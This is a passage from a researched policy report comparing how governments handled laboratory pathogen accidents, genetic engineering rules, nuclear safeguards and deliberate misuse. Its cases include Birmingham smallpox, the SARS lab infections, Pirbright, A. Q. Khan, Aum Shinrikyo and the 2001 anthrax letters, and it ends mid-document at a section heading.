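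The American nuclear industry may soon test how much INPO depends on these conditions. Dozens of new companies want to build reactors, and several are reluctant to join INPO. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers, according to Camacho. Insurers may eventually push the others to join, because they use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified the agency's planned cut in inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But INPO helped to build that culture with the NRC's backing, and its criticism of Peach Bottom achieved little until the NRC acted.

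## Which countries kept genetic engineering and dangerous pathogens under control?

Genetic engineering has caused no known disaster in any country. The rules probably had little to do with this, because the hazard turned out to be much smaller than scientists feared in the 1970s. Dangerous natural microbes have been harder to control. Laboratories and vaccine factories in Britain, the Soviet Union, Singapore, Taiwan, China and the United States have accidentally infected or exposed people or animals. Some of those governments found the source within days, while the Soviet government lied about one accident for thirteen years.

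### Two sets of rules for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and settle in people's intestines. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to postpone the most worrying experiments. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

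In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that genetic engineering research should resume under strict guidelines. The American and British governments then took different approaches to controlling it.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. Universities had to follow them as a condition of their grants, but companies that took no NIH money did not. Bills in Congress to extend the rules to companies failed, although many followed the guidelines voluntarily. NIH could punish violations by cutting grants. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH cut off some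 of his funding.

Britain set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in 1976 to examine laboratories' proposals, assess the hazards and advise on precautions (Hansard, 1976). At first the system was only advisory. From 1 August 1978, regulations under the 1974 workplace safety law required laboratories to notify the authorities before starting genetic manipulation work (Hansard, 1978). The rule covered companies as well as universities, and HSE, the workplace inspectorate, could enforce it.

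Britain therefore closed the gap that the United States left open, but neither country had a known serious accident with recombinant DNA. In the 1980s a British minister told Parliament that experts increasingly thought the physical hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared" (Hansard's *Genetic manipulation advisory group*). A later review, *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections*, found very few reports of infections or accidents from genetically modified organisms.

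When a hazard is small, a clean record is weak evidence about how well a country's rules work. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident was 1 in 10,000 under loose rules and 1 in 100,000 under strict rules. The chance of going fifty years without one would be 99.5 percent under loose rules and 99.95 percent under strict rules. If the yearly chances had been 1 in 20 and 1 in 200, as some people feared, the chances of a clean record would have been 8 percent and 78 percent, and a clean record would have been good evidence for the strict rules.

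*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) cites the history of the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. That history shows that scientists can agree to stop experiments, write rules and mostly obey them, but it can't show that such rules would have contained a serious danger, since there doesn't seem to have been one.

A less obvious advantage of the British arrangement was that officials could relax it safely. When the advisory group reviewed its guidelines in 1980, a minister pointed out that the workplace safety law would still cover any experiments the group exempted (Hansard (1980)). The American government had no general law of this kind for genetic engineering, so a company outside its guidelines answered mainly to whatever local rules existed.

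### Eight accidents with dangerous microbes

Most countries sort laboratories by how well they contain microbes. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the American version. Biosafety level 1 is an ordinary bench where staff wear gloves and a lab coat. Level 4 is an airtight laboratory with filtered air, for microbes that may kill people and have no vaccine or treatment. The accidents below happened at several of these levels.

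| Accident | Who oversaw the work | Who noticed first | People infected | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1978 (smallpox) | University, with a government advisory group | Hospital doctors | 2, of whom 1 died | New advisory committee; WHO confined the virus to two laboratories |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 (anthrax) | Soviet military | Hospital doctors | At least 66 deaths | Official admission in 1992 |
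| Singapore, 2003 (SARS) | The agency that owned the laboratory | Hospital doctors | 1 | A single national law (2005) |
| Taiwan, 2003 (SARS) | Military | Hospital doctors | 1 | Laboratory closed for investigation |
| Beijing, 2004 (SARS) | The agency that owned the laboratory | Hospital doctors | 9, of whom 1 died | National laboratory regulations (2004) |
| Pirbright, Britain, 2007 (foot-and-mouth) | Agriculture ministry | A farmer | None; livestock on 8 farms | HSE took over inspections |
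| United States, 2014 (anthrax, influenza) | The health and agriculture departments | Laboratory staff | None | Halt to shipments; pause in some research funding |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 (brucella) | Agriculture officials | Staff and students nearby | More than 6,000 | Factory lost its licence to make the vaccine |

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She fell ill in August 1978 and died a month later, the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered, and health officials traced, vaccinated or quarantined hundreds of people. The British government's Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group had twice inspected the laboratory and let its smallpox work continue, even though the World Health Organization had told the laboratory that it fell short of international standards.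 Another photographer at the same medical school had caught a milder form of smallpox in 1966.

An official inquiry criticised the laboratory's practices and concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct. HSE prosecuted the university, but the magistrates acquitted it because nobody could prove how Parker caught the virus. The British inspectors were experts but still missed the danger, partly because they came every few years and saw only how staff behaved when expecting a visit.

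In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The plant was part of a secret weapons programme, so no civilian inspector could enter it. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital's records, but two local pathologists kept their own notes and tissue samples. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. A Russian and American team then mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Estimates of the death toll still differ because of the concealment. The team counted 66 deaths, while *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists more than 100.

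The three SARS accidents come closest to a fair comparison, because they involved the same virus within eight months. SARS, a severe lung disease, had killed nearly 800 people by July 2003, when WHO declared that it had stopped spreading. In September, a doctoral student in Singapore who worked on a different virus developed a fever. His hospital tested him for SARS, which had spread in the city that spring, and the result was positive. The samples he worked with also contained the SARS virus. He infected nobody, and within weeks a review panel that included foreign experts reported poor record-keeping and training at his laboratory.

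In December, a military scientist in Taiwan caught the virus while cleaning up a spill in a level 4 laboratory, the most secure type. He attended a conference in Singapore, fell ill on his return and stayed at home for several days before going to hospital. He infected nobody either, but this was partly luck, since he had taken two international flights while infected.

The Beijing accident was worse. A postgraduate student at the National Institute of Virology fell ill in late March 2004 and travelled by train between Beijing and her home province. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus to others. Officials announced the outbreak about four weeks after the student fell ill. They then isolated hundreds of contacts and stopped the outbreak at nine cases.

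Published accounts disagree even about this well-known accident. Manheim and Lewis place it in a level 2 laboratory and give two counts of the people infected in the community, 6 and 11. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a more recent review, attributes four infections to a level 3 laboratory. The accounts of the laboratory may be compatible, because the institute had a level 3 laboratory but its staff probably caught the virus in an ordinary one, from material that colleagues had wrongly believed was dead. Nobody recognised the disease when two of the four fell ill in February, so the institute missed an earlier chance to find the fault.

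In August 2007, a farmer in southern England reported cattle with foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but devastates livestock farming. Scientists quickly matched the virus to a strain in use at nearby Pirbright, where a government-funded institute and a private vaccine company shared a site. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains and that vehicles had carried contaminated soil off the site. The institute, the company and the agriculture ministry had known for years that the drains needed replacing, but had not found the money.

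The ministry licensed and inspected Pirbright and was also one of its main funders, so if it ordered new drains, it might have to help pay for them. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict of interest before Fukushima. An independent review recommended moving Pirbright's inspections to HSE, and the British government did so.

In 2014, accidents also happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American national public health agency, which helped to write and enforce the rules. In June, CDC scientists sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories without making sure that the bacteria were dead. Staff later noticed living bacteria, and dozens of people took antibiotics as a precaution. The CDC then discovered that another of its laboratories had contaminated a mild influenza sample with a far more dangerous strain and shipped it to the agriculture department.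 The recipients had noticed the contamination in May, but the CDC's leaders did not hear about it until July. The agency halted shipments from its most secure laboratories, and in October the White House paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

In the summer of 2019, a factory making an animal vaccine in Lanzhou, in north-west China, used expired disinfectant, and the bacteria that cause brucellosis escaped in its waste gas. The wind carried them towards a veterinary research institute, where students and staff tested positive in November. Officials announced about 180 infections in December. The total had passed 3,000 by September 2020 and 6,000 by November. Brucellosis rarely kills and hardly ever spreads between people, so the accident was more like a chemical release than an epidemic. The slow growth of the official count means that most of those infected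 went untested for about a year.

### Why nobody can rank countries by their laboratory accidents

These eight accidents are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Manheim and Lewis tried to be more systematic, collecting 71 accidental and deliberate exposures from 1975 to 2016 from newspapers, books, official documents and academic papers. An earlier review that searched only medical journals had found three of the 71. Manheim and Lewis call their list a "generously underestimated lower bound" for the United States and think it probably misses even more elsewhere.

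American laboratories appear most often on the list, but this is weak evidence that they were the most dangerous, because many entries come from documents that campaigners obtained under the American freedom of information law. The list also has mistakes, such as labelling smallpox a bacterium and placing Singapore in the United States, so it is more useful as a guide to individual events than for statistics.

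An influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned in 1977 and infected millions of people. Many scientists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, and Manheim and Lewis list it as an accident of unclear origin. The origin of COVID-19 is also in dispute, and WHO's advisers said in 2025 that China had not shared the information they needed to settle it. If that pandemic began in a laboratory, China has by far the worst record of any country. If it didn't, China's known record is still poor because of Beijing and Lanzhou, but it is not by far the worst.

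Medical researchers have also reviewed published reports of infections among laboratory workers. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found 309 infected people, eight of whom died. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues) extended the period to 2024 and found 712. Three more years are unlikely to have produced 400 extra infections, so most of the increase probably comes from differences in how the two teams searched. Because the totals seem to depend so heavily on the search method, they cannot be used to rank countries.

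Official reports are more complete where they exist. American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of them involved an infection, and none of the infected workers died or infected anyone else. Canada's compulsory system, described earlier, also records many exposures and very few infections. But Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* finds that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, so such figures can't be used to compare countries.

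*Modeling risk of inadvertent laboratory origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, 2025) used incidents from 2000 to 2024 to build statistical models of which ones lead to deaths or large outbreaks. The model for deaths scored 0.88 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means it would rank a random fatal incident as riskier than a random non-fatal one 88 percent of the time. The model for large outbreaks scored 0.77. Both had low precision, meaning that many of the incidents they flagged did not lead to a death or an outbreak. Because the models only cover reported incidents, they can't show whether a government's oversight prevents incidents.

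Chatham House attributes most laboratory accidents to avoidable human error and inadequate procedures, and Blacksell and colleagues found procedural errors behind 69 percent of the accidents they studied. These findings call for some caution because an institution that investigates itself has an interest in blaming a careless technician rather than its budget or managers. At Pirbright, an investigator who looked only for human error could have blamed whoever drove through the mud, but the underlying problem was the unrepaired drains.

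### One law, a workplace inspectorate or many separate rules

Canada and Singapore each have a single law for dangerous microbes and one main agency to enforce it. Canada passed its law in 2009, and since 2015 laboratories have needed a federal licence, whoever pays for the research. Singapore passed the Biological Agents and Toxins Act in 2005, two years after its SARS accident, and put the health ministry in charge. The ministry can inspect laboratories, which need its approval to hold the most dangerous microbes. Both laws cover private companies.

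Britain has no single biological safety law, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces most of the relevant rules. Organisations must notify HSE of work with genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and of any move to new premises or change to their safety committee, according to HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?*. Since the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak linked to the Pirbright site, HSE has also inspected laboratories that hold dangerous animal pathogens. HSE does not fund the research it inspects, which is probably more important than whether the rules are in one statute or several.

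American biosafety rules depend on the microbe, the type of experiment and who funds it. The main safety manual is advisory. The NIH guidelines bind institutions that take NIH money. Only the "select agent" regulations, which cover a fixed list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins, apply to everyone and carry legal penalties. A company using its own money to work on a microbe that isn't on the list can therefore avoid most federal biosafety rules, much as it could in 1976.

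A U.S. executive order of May 2025 halted federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a microbe more harmful, for example by helping it spread. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for such work and sends proposals that might fall under the ban to a single independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days.

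Much of the new system still depends on researchers' own judgement. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and the review body may check up to 25 percent of the proposals declared to fall outside it. If 20 scientists a year wrongly declared their work outside the policy and the body checked the full 25 percent at random, it would check about five of them. A scientist who fails to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal research money for up to five years.

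The policy's main weakness, acknowledged in a footnote, is that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would need further legislation. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own instructions, so nobody can judge yet how the system works. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) thinks the definitions are too broad and will hamper research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a University of Minnesota news report, an ASM officer said the government should instead spend on safer facilities and training.

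NIH is also replacing the guidelines that followed Asilomar. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover natural microbes and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms. It would apply to every relevant project at an institution that receives any NIH money, even if someone else funds the project. Under the new reporting rules summarised by NIH (2026), institutions would have to report every incident in a level 3 or 4 laboratory, including possible exposures. A company that takes no NIH money would still be exempt.

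The gap for private companies may be fairly small at the highest containment level. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found private owners for only 2 of the 66 level 4 laboratories whose ownership it could establish. But some of the riskiest experiments take place in "level 3 plus" laboratories, which add their own precautions to the standard level 3 ones. No international guidance defines these laboratories. Koblentz (2023), a biosecurity scholar who helped produce the Global BioLabs data, told Congress that almost no research shows that the added precautions provide enough extra safety.

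China's Biosecurity Law, passed in October 2020 and in force since April 2021, covers laboratories, epidemics, genetic engineering, invasive species and biological weapons in one statute. It bars private individuals from running laboratories that handle pathogens, and bars anyone from concealing or delaying reports of infectious disease. The law assigns policy coordination to national security leaders and leaves everyday supervision to several ministries, mainly health for human diseases and agriculture for animal ones. Chinese officials have tended to fail more at reporting problems to their superiors than at writing rules.

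### What the Global BioLabs scores measure

The Global BioLabs project scored the laws of all 27 countries and territories that had or planned a level 4 laboratory in 2023. The maximum score is 48 points: 20 for biosafety (accidents), 18 for biosecurity (theft and misuse) and 10 for oversight of research whose results someone could misuse. A country gets most of its points by having laws or regulations on specific topics, such as training, inventories or incident reports, each worth one point. The table shows some of the results and the project's percentile score for the general quality of government, which ranks the 27 only against one another.

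| Country | Biosafety (20) | Biosecurity (18) | Dual-use research (10) | Total (48) | Quality of government (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 | 46 | 86 |
| United States | 19 | 18 | 5 | 42 | 60 |
| Britain | 18 | 17 | 5 | 40 | 76 |
| Taiwan | 18 | 14 | 3 | 35 | 71 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 | 33 | 25 |
| Singapore | 18 | 13 | 0 | 31 | 77 |
| Russia | 15 | 12 | 0 | 27 | 9 |
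| India | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 30 |

Britain, Taiwan, China and Singapore all have the same biosafety score, although their governments handled accidents very differently. This is partly because all four changed their rules after the accidents, as many countries do. It's also because the score is based on laws, and King's College London warns that it does not measure enforcement or how well laboratories comply. Russia gets 15 points out of 20 for biosafety but ties for last place in quality of government.

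The scores also depend on the weights. Canada's lead over the United States comes entirely from research oversight, where a single national law is worth four points. Whistleblower protection counts three times, once in each category, so a country without it loses three points for one missing law. China, Taiwan and Singapore all lack it on this measure.

The project found a correlation of 0.61 between its legal scores and an average of countries' scores for quality of government and political stability. Better-governed, more stable countries therefore tend to have more complete laws, but this average accounts for only about 37 percent of the variation in legal scores. Nobody has tested whether the legal scores or the average predict accidents, and the known accidents are too few and too unevenly reported for a good test.

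A second comparison shows how much the results depend on method. GAO compared the published guidance of ten G20 members with ten main components of American practice. Canada's documents matched all ten and Japan's matched none, according to CIDRAP's *Federal report*. Yet Japan has 19 of the 20 points for biosafety in the Global BioLabs table. GAO looked for text similar to American guidance, and it acknowledges that it may have missed some members' documents. It found that China's guidance for the most dangerous microbes was among the three closest to the American version. Like King's College London, GAO did not assess enforcement.

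### Who found out first, and whom they told

In seven of the eight accidents, somebody outside the laboratory or factory noticed first. This share exaggerates how often laboratories miss their own mistakes, because an accident that staff catch early usually becomes one of hundreds of routine reports that the public never hears about. But it suggests that ordinary hospitals and vets are an important part of a country's capacity to control laboratories, although the national scores leave them out.

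The SARS accidents support this. Doctors in Singapore promptly tested a feverish laboratory worker for the disease, while hospital staff in Beijing did not connect a sick student's illness to the virology institute the student came from in time. Singapore may also have been lucky, since its patient was probably less infectious. SARS spreads mainly when patients are already very ill, which gives hospitals time to isolate them. People can spread influenza before they feel sick, so the same doctors might not have contained an accident with that virus.

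A country with expert scientists can still conceal an accident. The Soviet Union had excellent microbiologists, and the pathologists at Sverdlovsk correctly diagnosed the disease and kept evidence of it, but the state used its power over doctors and newspapers to protect a military secret. In Michael Mann's terms, the state's despotic power undermined its infrastructural power, because silencing the hospital made it harder for the health service to protect the city.

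Officials' incentives can also change quickly within one country. In April 2003, China's leaders dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing for hiding the scale of the SARS epidemic. A year later, officials announced the laboratory outbreak within days of identifying it, and the head of the national disease control agency eventually resigned over it. This fits the Chinese evidence on promotion rules and workplace deaths. The slow count in Lanzhou suggests that local officials dealing with less frightening diseases either forgot the lesson of 2003 or never learned it.

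A free press was not essential to disclosure. The same party has governed Singapore since independence, but its government made the 2003 infection public and invited foreign experts to investigate it. It had strong reasons to do so, because the city depends on trade and travel and SARS had just harmed both. A government without those reasons may need pressure from journalists, courts or foreign scientists.

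An inspector's independence from the operator matters more for finding faults before an accident than for admitting the accident afterwards. Governments run most of the world's highest-security laboratories. Of the 66 level 4 laboratories with known owners, 41 belong to public health bodies and 13 are defence laboratories. A government that inspects these laboratories is therefore usually inspecting itself, which is much less common in the chemical industry. The British and American governments had this conflict of interest at Pirbright and the CDC. Faults went uncorrected in both places, but both governments published what had gone wrong.

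Laboratories in open countries also hide accidents. In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in a laboratory that handled select agents, and the university did not report it as the law required. The Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, uncovered the case the following year by requesting the university's records. The CDC then suspended the university's work with select agents, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay a $1 million fine. The United States had an expert regulator, a reporting law and penalties, but the CDC acted only after outsiders used their right to see the records.

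## Did the same capacities prevent deliberate misuse?

The same capacities did not reliably prevent deliberate misuse. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States all had capable governments, yet each failed to stop a person or group that officials had reason to suspect or could have identified as a risk. Some of the most capable states also built weapons themselves. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and India set off its first nuclear explosion with material from a research reactor that it had promised to use only for peaceful purposes.

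An IAEA advisory group distinguishes safety, which aims to prevent accidents, from security, which aims to prevent intentional acts such as sabotage or the theft of nuclear material. If two backup pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, independently of each other, both will fail together about once in 10,000 attempts. That estimate doesn't apply to sabotage, because a saboteur would disable both pumps.

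Security also depends on different officials than safety does. Reactor inspectors check pipes and procedures, but preventing theft requires knowing who has access, what they are buying and whom they are writing to. Police, customs officers and intelligence services do most of that work.

### Weapons from civilian programmes

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. In the same period it was starting a huge expansion of its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the main history of the subject, puts the staff at 65,000 across civilian research centres, ministries and agencies. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, managed a secret part of the work.

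A programme of that size needs trained microbiologists, secure laboratories, steady funding and ministries that carry out orders, as does a good biosafety system. Soviet state capacity therefore increased the danger, and the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was one result. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

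Before India's nuclear test, its foreign suppliers had asked for a promise of peaceful use but had little power to check it. Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India agreed that the reactor and its products would be "employed for peaceful purposes only" (quoted in Abraham and Ramana). On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, partly because of that promise.

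The suppliers had foreseen the risk. By 1968, Canadian officials were worried that India might be developing a nuclear device. According to the US State Department's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a cable from the day of the test, the United States told India in 1970 that it would not accept explosives as a peaceful use. But Canada had negotiated safeguards too late to insist on strong ones. An American memo published by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents, described Canada as already "so enmeshed" in the project that it had to settle for weaker ones.

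American intelligence agencies did not predict India's 1974 nuclear test. Their own review found that each had assumed another was mainly responsible for finding hard evidence, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*.

State capacity affects how easily a country can make nuclear weapons, but its leaders decide whether to try. Japan, Germany and Canada could have built them and did not. Pakistan and North Korea, two of the nine countries that now have them, built theirs despite much weaker civil administrations.

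### How governments check one another

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India never signed, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to detect diversion of this material to weapons. Each government runs a national accounting system. At each plant, the operator measures the material at the start of a period, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves and compares the result with what is there at the end. IAEA inspectors check these records, take their own measurements, and use cameras and seals between visits.

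Accounting for nuclear material works well at a power reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. It is harder at a plant that handles plutonium in bulk. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 percent, an honest operator's records could be off by 80 kg. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and frequent checks.

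A government can also hide a whole site. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret enrichment programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but countries can decline to join it. Safeguards did detect cheating in North Korea, where IAEA samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but the programme continued. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

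In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The actual number is still far lower, probably in part because of safeguards. But American alliances, the cost of a weapons programme and diplomatic pressure also held countries back, so we cannot measure how much safeguards contributed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, extends checks to ordinary industry. Governments must declare any chemical weapons and any civilian plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then inspect them. Each member must also make chemical weapons a crime under its own law. By July 2023, the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. But Syria joined in 2013 without declaring everything, and OPCW investigators later concluded that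 its forces had used chemical weapons after joining. A member can demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Negotiators worked on a verification agreement until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not detect cheating and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The objection is partly sound, because microbes multiply, so inspectors cannot check quantities against records as they do for plutonium, and a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. These problems are a weaker argument against allowing any visits at all, since a weapons programme that employs 65,000 people is hard to hide from an inspector who can walk in and ask questions.

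### What Dutch officials knew about A. Q. Khan

In May 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch laboratory FDO, a subcontractor for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Urenco is a British, Dutch and German venture that enriches uranium in centrifuges. The official security check was a questionnaire, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Khan visited the enrichment plant within a week of starting work, without clearance but with his employers' agreement. In late 1974, he had 16 days of unsupervised access to secret German designs that he was translating.

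*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, explains that Britain and Germany, as partners in the project, had to approve any outsider who worked on it. A Dutch security officer did not tell them about Khan and later had to retire early. FDO also let Khan take documents home to translate.

Frits Veerman, a photographer who worked with Khan at FDO, twice telephoned its parent company anonymously in 1975 to report his suspicions about a foreign colleague, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021). In September 1976, he gave the company's directors a detailed account, with an officer of the Dutch security service present. He said that Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings. FDO applied for permission to dismiss him in October 1977, and he lost his job in July 1978. In 2020, the Dutch whistleblowers' authority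 concluded that his reports had probably contributed to the dismissal.

The government had acted, but only a little. In 1975, a security official at the economics ministry had Khan moved away from centrifuge work, and a limited inquiry found no reason to go further. Khan left for Pakistan that December. Prosecutors began a criminal investigation only around 1979, after Pakistan's enrichment project had become known. A court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

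Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister, defended the delay in a 2006 debate in the lower house of the Dutch parliament. He argued that prosecutors had needed hard evidence of a crime and that Veerman's warnings had never reached them. That may excuse the prosecutors but not the state, whose security service had heard the warnings in 1976. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975, gave another reason. According to the news site Expatica, he said American officials had suggested that blocking Khan's access would be enough. Laufer also reports that American intelligence twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, so that it could keep watching him. Donner had told parliament that he knew of no evidence of American influence. The court's file on the case had disappeared, probably in a routine clear-out.

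Officials also used the wrong test. Security vetting assessed whether a person could be trusted with secrets, and *Part 1* points out that it was not designed to keep weapons technology away from particular countries. American studies had found before the early 1970s that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, and in the 1960s the United States had pressed the Dutch to classify the technology. It is therefore hard to accept what Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economics minister in 2006, told parliament, that nobody had seen centrifuges as a proliferation threat until the early 1970s. India's test in May 1974 then gave Pakistan an obvious motive.

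The importance of Khan's access is uncertain. Laufer writes that Khan left with copied blueprints and the details of nearly 100 suppliers, while Brinkhorst thought he had probably taken no blueprints. The official Dutch inquiry of 1979 still concluded that Pakistan had saved considerable time. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge parts to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea.

Governments have since relied more on export licensing, which requires companies to get permission before selling listed goods abroad. The main nuclear suppliers agreed on common rules after India's test, and the EU has regulated dual-use exports since 1994. The EU regulation includes a "catch-all" rule that lets officials require a licence for unlisted goods if they are suspicious of the buyer. Brinkhorst told parliament that by 2006 buyers had almost stopped seeking the most advanced goods from the West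 and were looking for simpler, unlisted ones. He rejected a general ban on passing on dangerous knowledge because it would also criminalise useful work, such as research on animal diseases, and because knowledge in people's heads is hard to license.

### Four months in Japan

On 27 June 1994, members of the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in a residential part of the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995, the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 and injuring thousands.

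Japan's police had stronger evidence about the Aum cult than the Dutch had about Khan. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* reviews a 2025 book on the case by Takashi Kakimi, who ran the National Police Agency's criminal investigation bureau. According to the review, police knew by August 1994 that an affiliate of the cult had bought chemicals that could be used to make sarin, and that one of the Matsumoto victims was a judge hearing a case about the cult. That autumn, officers took soil from near an Aum site where residents had complained of fumes, and on 16 November the agency's laboratory confirmed that it contained traces of sarin. The police planned to raid the cult on 22 March 1995, but the subway attack came two days earlier.

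The experts had done their job, but nobody with the authority to act on their result did so for four months. Only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction over the cult. The national agency wanted Tokyo's larger and better-trained force to lead, but Aum was not a suspect in any case there until February 1995, when members kidnapped a man in the city and he died. The search warrant for the raid cited the kidnapping. Japan had no law specifically against making or possessing sarin until April 1995.

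Police also reasonably feared for their officers' lives, since a badly equipped raid could have ended in a massacre. They needed protective suits from the military, but four months was a long time to arrange that. Kakimi has said he feels responsible for the indecision, according to the Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*. The review also notes that six members of the Tokyo police belonged to the cult, so someone may have warned it of the raid.

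The chemical convention's inspectors would probably not have found the cult's plant, because the cult would not have declared it. But the convention requires governments to pass the kind of criminal law that Japan lacked, and under such a law the laboratory result would itself have been evidence of a crime.

### The American anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

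If the FBI was right, the Army had the means to spot the risk. A federal judge authorised a panel of psychiatrists and other experts to study Ivins's medical records. The panel concluded that his long history of mental illness should have disqualified him from working with dangerous microbes, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. The Army could have obtained the records, but nobody had pursued them. The Army gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not require periodic rechecks until 2009, according to CBS News.

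This looks easier in hindsight because the panel knew whom it was looking for. Suppose 10,000 people have access to dangerous microbes and one of them would use the microbes to kill. A check that catches nine out of ten dangerous people and wrongly flags one in 100 harmless people would probably flag the dangerous person, along with about 100 harmless scientists.

The panel recommended making the release of medical records a condition of a clearance, according to The Washington Times (2011). Like punishing workers who report their own mistakes, such a rule can leave the employer knowing less than before, because a scientist who could lose a career by seeing a psychiatrist may not see one.

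Before 2002, the government also had no complete list of the laboratories that kept dangerous microbes, because federal rules covered only those that shipped them to one another. A 2002 law required every laboratory that kept them to register, and the FBI began to vet everyone with access. Better vetting may have reduced the risk from each person, but Congress also greatly increased spending on biodefence research, so more people came to handle the microbes.

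### Does openness help attackers?

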